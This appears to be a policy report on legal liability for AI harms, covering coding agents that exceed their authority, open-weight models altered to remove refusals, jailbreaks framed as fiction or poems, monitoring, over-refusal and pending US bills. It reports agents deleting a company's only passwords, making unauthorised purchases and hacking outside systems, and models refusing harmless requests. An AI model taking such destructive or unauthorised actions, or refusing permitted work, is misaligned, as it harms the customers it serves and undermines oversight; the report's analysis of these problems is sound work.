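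How often a coding agent does more than it was asked depends heavily on how its software handles permission. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding products in about 7,500 runs. In one task, an agent asked to tidy a folder also deleted the only copy of a company's passwords. Products that let the agent act freely had overreach rates of 5.4 to 27.7 per cent, depending on the model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had rates of 0.2 to 4.5 per cent. The rate for one Claude model ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 per cent, depending on which product it ran in.

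So a safer design clearly exists, and its main drawback is inconvenience. Users buy agents so that they don't have to approve every step, and many would switch off a tool that kept interrupting them. That inconvenience therefore explains this gap better than the legal line does. When OpenAI tested its models in realistic office software, the share of runs with an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, fell from 18.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent for Astra. With OpenAI's standard instructions about when to ask for approval, it fell from 8.0 to 3.0 per cent. Business customers will not keep paying for an agent that destroys their files, so OpenAI had good reason to make this improvement without any lawsuit.

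The law may give the developer little reason to train against this kind of failure. A company that loses its database has suffered a financial loss, so it would usually have to sue under its contract, where a cap on damages is more likely to be enforced. The customer could bear most of the cost even though the developer can't blame a user.

### Open models altered after release

Anyone can download an open-weight model and change its parameters, including those that make it refuse requests. In 2023 researchers removed the refusals from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Bahrad Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) tracked 8,608 online repositories of models altered to weaken their safeguards, and tested 20 of those models. The unaltered models complied with about 19 per cent of unsafe requests and the altered ones with about 80 per cent. Many of the altered models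 were small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

Some licences forbid harmful use, but others let people do almost anything with the model. A court would probably put most of the blame on whoever altered the model or used the altered copy. The original developer could still have trouble arguing that the change was unforeseeable when thousands of altered models are publicly available. The developer also cannot update or recall copies already downloaded, so the safeguards have to work from the start.

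Nobody yet has a reliable way to prevent people from retraining a released model for harmful uses. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) showed that removing material about dangerous biology from the training data made a model much harder to retrain for that purpose. The method suits specialised knowledge but would do little against fraud or harassment, because writing a threatening letter takes the same skills as writing a polite one. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that the result did not reach OpenAI's threshold for high risk. That test focused on catastrophic harms and largely left out ordinary crime.

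Technical difficulty explains most of this gap. A developer can choose not to release the model, but that would also keep it from researchers, small companies and people who want to keep their data on their own machines. The law may influence that decision more than it influences training, since a developer that expected to pay for all harm done with altered copies would probably keep its best models closed.

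### What stricter safeguards would cost

Developers can fairly reply that every safeguard blocks some innocent users. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it admitted that the model's safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and sometimes blocked harmless requests. Refusing too often can also hurt the people a safeguard is meant to protect. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) cites evidence that abrupt refusals can distress users seeking emotional support.

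There is a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but better training can reduce it. Claude Mythos 5.1, which handled some harmful requests worse than other recent Claude models, rarely refused harmless ones about sensitive subjects. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both measures in OpenAI's own tests, although SecureBio found that the version with full safeguards also refused more harmless requests. A developer in a hurry may still have to accept a model that refuses either too much or too little.

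Monitoring reduces users' privacy. A single message may look harmless when a month of messages would not, so OpenAI now has a system that combines warning signs from different conversations. It can catch users who reveal a plan gradually, but it also lets a remark in one chat affect how ChatGPT treats them in another. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a guide for several professions, describes the same conflict, in which people expect privacy when they disclose suicidal thoughts, but preventing a suicide often requires telling someone.

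In August 2025, OpenAI said it might report imminent threats to other people to the police, but was not reporting self-harm cases because the conversations were so private. The families suing over shootings want it to report more. Sending police to every user who mentioned suicide could frighten people out of confiding in the chatbot, and they might not talk to anyone else instead.

Users are sometimes the best people to prevent the harm. In paired tests by Qu and colleagues, the coding agent Claude Code never overstepped when given an explicit statement of what it was allowed to touch, but did so in 17.1 per cent of tests without one. Writing two sentences takes a programmer almost no effort. But users rarely think to list everything an agent should leave alone, and a developer could design its product to prompt them for such a list. The argument for relying on users is weakest for a distressed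 teenager, who cannot supply the judgement that the safeguard is supposed to replace, and for someone whose photo a stranger has uploaded.

All six uses are well documented and common. The table gives the answers to the other four questions and groups the gaps by the explanation that fits them best.

| Explanation | Use | Do terms forbid or disclaim it? | Do developers publish a test? | What do independent tests find? | Who would mostly pay? |
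|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the legal line | Sexualised images of real people | Forbidden | None apparent for Grok's photo editing | Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, later 29 of 43 | The person pictured, or the user if identified |
| Consistent with the legal line | Legal and financial reliance | Disclaimed | Some tests of factual errors | Courts keep finding invented cases; less evidence on finance | The professional or customer |
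| Both explanations plausible | Medical reliance | Disclaimed | Yes, but mostly of the model alone | People using a chatbot identified a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases | Unsettled |
| Both explanations plausible | Fiction or schoolwork framing | Forbidden if the purpose is harmful | Yes, as part of jailbreak tests | Unsafe answers rose from about 8% to 43% when requests became poems | Mostly an adult user; less so a child |
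| Better explained by difficulty | Long conversations | Length is allowed; self-harm is forbidden | Yes | Failure to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with more context | The developer, if a court finds a defect that caused the harm |
| Better explained by difficulty | Altered open-weight models | Depends on the licence | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Altered models complied with about 80% of unsafe requests | The person who altered or used the model |
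| Better explained by cost | Agents exceeding their authority | Usually no misuse to forbid | Yes | Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs | Often the customer, because the loss is financial |

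## Proposals to redraw the line

Lawmakers could close some of these gaps by changing who pays for harm. Several American bills would make developers liable for harms whose costs now fall mostly on users or victims, while others would protect developers from claims they face today. Two California statutes are already in force. The federal proposals are much less certain, because every bill pending in Congress lapses on 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins.

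### Wider developer liability

The AI LEAD Act, introduced on 29 September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would create a federal right to sue over harm from an AI system (Congressional Record, 2025). The bill classes every AI system as a product, which would end the argument over whether ChatGPT is a service. It defines design to include choosing training data, training, fine-tuning, testing and "unexpected skills or behaviors". Under that definition, choosing what to train against would be a design decision.

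Under the bill, a plaintiff could claim careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". For a design claim, she would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. California's test is easier for plaintiffs, who could probably still use it because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict and lets states offer stronger protection.

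The bill's biggest change would be to cover financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, which product liability now largely ignores. An investor who lost his savings on a chatbot's advice could sue its developer, and so could a woman whose photo a stranger had turned into a sexualised image. These two gaps fit the legal line best, and the bill would give developers a direct financial reason to train against both.

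A user who harmed someone by intentionally misusing a system would also be liable, but the developer would remain liable for its own share. The bill has no rule on how a victim's carelessness affects damages, so courts would have to decide how much weight to give Adam Raine's alleged evasion of the safeguards. Section 201 would void contract terms that waive rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. It would probably void the $100 caps, and perhaps the arbitration clauses.

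Supporters of the AI LEAD Act include the Transparency Coalition and the children's group Fairplay, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025) argued that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog on defending manufacturers, criticised the bill's finding that chatbots had exploited teenagers who later died, because no court had established liability. The bill would also apply to new suits over injuries that predate it, which the National Law Review thought might be unfair. That provision could compensate victims, but it cannot change how developers trained models they have already released. PolicySoup's tracker page, *AI LEAD Act*, lists the bill as still in committee.

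The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures in July 2026. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis) directly addresses jailbreaks by requiring a court deciding whether a model is defective to consider whether its safeguards were "reasonably robust against foreseeable circumvention". The thriller trick would then count as evidence about the product as well as about the user. Courts can already reach the same result under existing defect law, but the bill would spare plaintiffs from having to persuade each judge to do so.

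The model bill also reduces the advantage of not testing. Courts would consider how rigorous and independent a developer's red-teaming was, so avoiding tests in order not to create evidence would itself be evidence against the developer. The developer would also have to keep its test results for six years, and a court could hold missing records against it.

Both bills would make it harder for developers to blame people who alter open-weight models. Under the institute's bill, the original developer stays responsible for changes it knew or should have known the release would make possible. The AI LEAD Act protects a developer from liability only for modifications it had not authorised or reasonably anticipated. Developers now anticipate that people will remove a model's refusals, so they would have more reason to keep dangerous material out of the training data.

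In the garage fire, the institute's bill would probably let the neighbour collect her whole $1 million from the developer, as she could under the EU directive, and leave the developer to pursue the man for his share. The bill would also void terms of service that limit claims or dictate where users must bring them. Congress could do this for arbitration clauses, but a state could not easily do so because federal law protects them.

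A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm without proof of a defect. The distinction between defect and misuse would no longer matter for these harms, since the developer would be liable whether an attacker had used an ingenious jailbreak or simply asked the model for help. No state appears to have enacted either bill.

In late September 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, Hawley announced another bill. It would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would apply criminal hacking laws to both, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, called it the AI Agent Accountability Act and identified Democratic senator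 Chris Murphy as its co-sponsor. LaCasse and Roll Call described the bill as planned, but Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had introduced it.

The senators argued that liability would give companies more incentive to stop rogue agents and other harms, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. But recklessness usually means ignoring a known danger, so it is harder to prove than a defect. The bill would put most pressure on a developer that released agents after its own tests had shown them breaking into other systems. At the hearing, law professor Paul Ohm went further and recommended strict liability for deaths and serious injuries linked to AI cyberattacks. Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China.

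A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The neighbour is a third party, but the draft is aimed at harm done by AI agents, so it might not help someone injured by instructions that a person carried out.

### Duties for particular harms

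California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, a category defined so broadly that it may include general assistants that can sustain a relationship with a user. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. They must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for these users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

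OpenAI's usage policy treats using ChatGPT for self-harm as a breach, but under SB 243, a user who expresses suicidal thoughts triggers the operator's duty to apply its safeguard. This gives developers a clear but shallow training target, because a chatbot can satisfy the referral requirement with one standard message and still handle the next fifty messages badly. Common Sense Media dropped its support for the bill after legislators narrowed it.

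AB 316, another California law in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Humanoid Liability, a website on AI and robot law, explains that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame the plaintiff. The statute therefore keeps the misuse defence but rules out the argument that neither the developer nor the user was responsible. This matters most for agents. If an agent asked to tidy a folder deletes a client's records, the client can sue the agent's developer and the business that used it, and neither can blame the software entirely. Few judges would have accepted that argument anyway, so the law may have changed developers' expectations very little.

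Other proposals would impose a duty of care, a general obligation to take reasonable precautions. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on Congress to make chatbot companies guard against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test for it and publish the results. Companies would still owe protection to a teenager who lied about her age or talked her way past a filter, since both are foreseeable. Developers would have more reason to train models to notice indirect signs of suicide risk, which chatbots still often miss.

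The group points out that companies can quietly abandon voluntary promises and have kept only about half of those they made to the White House in 2023. It also believes a duty to assess risks would probably have led OpenAI to catch the failings that Common Sense Media found in ChatGPT for Teens. That is less certain, because OpenAI was already testing its models for harm to minors. A legal duty would help more if someone outside the company helped choose the tests.

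Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would extend a duty of care to foreseeable harm in general, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The draft would override some state AI rules but let states adopt stronger protections.

### Narrower liability

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer from civil suits over errors when a doctor, lawyer, engineer or other professional uses its product to serve a client. To qualify for this protection, known as a safe harbour, the developer would have to publish a model card and the specification that governs the model's behaviour, tell professionals about known failures, and update those documents promptly. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or dishonestly. The bill does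 not appear to have advanced.

Under the RISE Act, the doctor alone would be responsible for a misdiagnosis that began with a chatbot's mistake, even if a better-trained model would have avoided it. The developer would have more reason to document errors and less to eliminate them. The best argument for the bill is that hospitals can afford to pay and would demand accurate models, provided the documentation lets them tell which models are accurate. The bill does not change the claims of patients who consult a chatbot at home.

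Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in early 2026, would shield the largest AI developers from liability when their models contribute to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and must have published its safety reports. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. It does not appear to have become law.

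With this threshold, a developer could owe damages for an attack that injured 99 people but nothing for one that injured 100. Victims of the larger attack could sue only the attacker, who could never pay. Developers would still have other reasons to train against biological weapons, but liability would no longer give them a reason to spend more on preventing the most harmful attacks.

Federal pre-emption, in which national law displaces state law, could help or hurt developers depending on what it displaces. In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Companies complain that they face too many different rules. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* counts about 100 AI measures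 enacted in 38 states in 2025.

The most important detail is whether pre-emption covers the common law, the judge-made rules that include most of product liability. Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI, has drafted a statute that would limit state rules on how developers design, train and test models but preserve the common law. Suits like the Raines' could continue under it, but a state law like the Future of Life Institute's would be in doubt. If Congress also displaced the common law and put nothing in its place, developers would have almost no liability for most of these harms.

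The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Congress can, but its members disagree about what should replace them. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono expects new members to favour heavy regulation and President Trump to veto it, and hopes for a light-touch compromise.

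### Approval before release, liability afterwards

*A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2017 article by the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld, proposes combining safety approval for self-driving cars before release with liability afterwards. Federal standards would use test results to determine whether the software drives safely enough. A crash would not by itself prove that an approved car was defective, but its maker would still be liable for coding errors, faulty hardware and inadequate warnings. The maker would know what it had to achieve before release, and courts would deal with failures the tests were not designed to catch.

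A regulator might require chatbots to pass tests of known tricks, including requests disguised as fiction. A developer whose model failed would have a defective product, while one whose model passed could more easily attribute a new and elaborate jailbreak to the user. Developers would therefore train hard against the tricks in the tests. The tests would be hard to choose. Cars have an obvious measure of safety in crashes per mile, but nobody has agreed how often a chatbot should resist a request disguised as fiction, and users invent new tricks faster than agencies write standards.

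Federal approval of a product can protect its maker from liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside a patient's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on its label. The Supreme Court held that federal approval of the device blocked the patient's claims under state law, so no jury decided whether Medtronic should have designed for that misuse. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over a drug's warnings even though the same agency had approved them. The two cases involved different statutes, and a law on AI approval would have to specify whether approval blocks such lawsuits.

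Senate negotiators were discussing a similar combination in September 2026. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could go to court to block some releases (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Because the draft concerned catastrophes, it would have added little pressure to train against everyday harms, and it could have reduced that pressure if it displaced laws like SB 243. The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

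### Would liability punish developers for adding safeguards?

Some critics argue that strict liability for imperfect safeguards penalises the companies that build them. The Chamber of Commerce made a version of this argument for Tesla, saying the company might have owed less if it had left driver assistance out of its cars.

Whether the argument works depends on how the rule is written. In the spending model's example, a class of failures causes $40 million of harm a year, and a $1.4 million safeguard halves it. A rule that makes a developer pay only when a safeguard it has installed fails would be perverse, because installing this one would cost the developer $21.4 million a year and doing nothing would cost nothing. But if the developer pays for all the harm from these failures, installing the safeguard cuts its total cost from $40 million to $21.4 million.

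Neither the AI LEAD Act nor the institute's bill contains the perverse rule. Both compare the product with what a reasonable developer would have made, so a model with no safeguards does worst. The analogy with Tesla is also weak, because a car without Autopilot is still an ordinary car, but leaving out refusals makes a chatbot more dangerous.

The objection is stronger for monitoring. American law can hold someone liable for carelessly performing a protective task they had no duty to take on, so a developer that flags dangerous conversations and mishandles them may be worse off than one that never looks. The institute's bill reduces this problem by treating poor monitoring as a sign of a defect. But it creates another, because a developer that matches the industry's best practice could still lose in court. A legislature could instead presume that a model is sound if it passes demanding independent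 tests, and let plaintiffs rebut the presumption.

### Small developers and open models

The AI LEAD Act has no size threshold, so a student who retrains a model and posts it online could be a developer under the same rules as OpenAI. The institute's bill is meant for frontier developers and mentions 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but it also covers anyone who develops a model that can work across two domains and could cause severe psychological harm if uncontrolled. A five-person team building a companion app might qualify. Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over millions of subscribers, but a small one may stop offering its product, as DuPont stopped supplying implant makers.

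The reply is that a small company's chatbot can hurt a teenager as badly as a large company's. Liability may still not protect teenagers from small companies, since a company can't pay more in damages than it has. Character.AI, a defendant in several of the best-known suits, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Requiring developers to carry insurance would help victims collect.

The institute's catastrophe bill makes some allowance for open-weight developers, who cannot withdraw a released model. It limits their liability to foreseeable harm and to five years after release, and it exempts universities. Even so, a company that had to insure for five years against any foreseeable harm strangers might do with its model would probably keep the model closed, and the bill does not account for what other people would lose if it did.

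### Lawful speech and over-blocking

The AI LEAD Act includes a finding that it would not implicate "expressive speech", but a finding cannot settle a constitutional question. The bill's coverage of reputational injury raises one, because the Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault. A developer that had taken all reasonable care over a false answer would argue that strict liability for it is unconstitutional. A negligence claim would avoid that problem because it requires fault.

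Even a constitutional law can lead companies to suppress lawful speech out of caution. In 2018 Congress exposed websites to more liability for sex trafficking, and Craigslist closed its entire personals section within days. On the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots, warning that it might lead companies to bar minors altogether.

Developers have a reason to make models refuse too much because they would pay for the harm a model does but earn only part of the value it creates. If a chatbot persuades a man with chest pains to go to hospital, it may save his life, but the developer earns only his $20 subscription. If it wrongly reassures him, the developer may owe millions. The developer could reduce that risk by having the chatbot refuse to discuss chest pain, even though this would be bad for patients.

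The risk of losing customers gives developers some reason to avoid needless refusals. The risk-benefit test does too, because courts applying it weigh the burden on users. Strict liability without a defect test leaves out that burden, which is a good reason to confine it to catastrophes, where few innocent users need the forbidden answer. For everyday subjects, a legislature that requires safety tests could also require developers to report wrongful refusals alongside dangerous answers.
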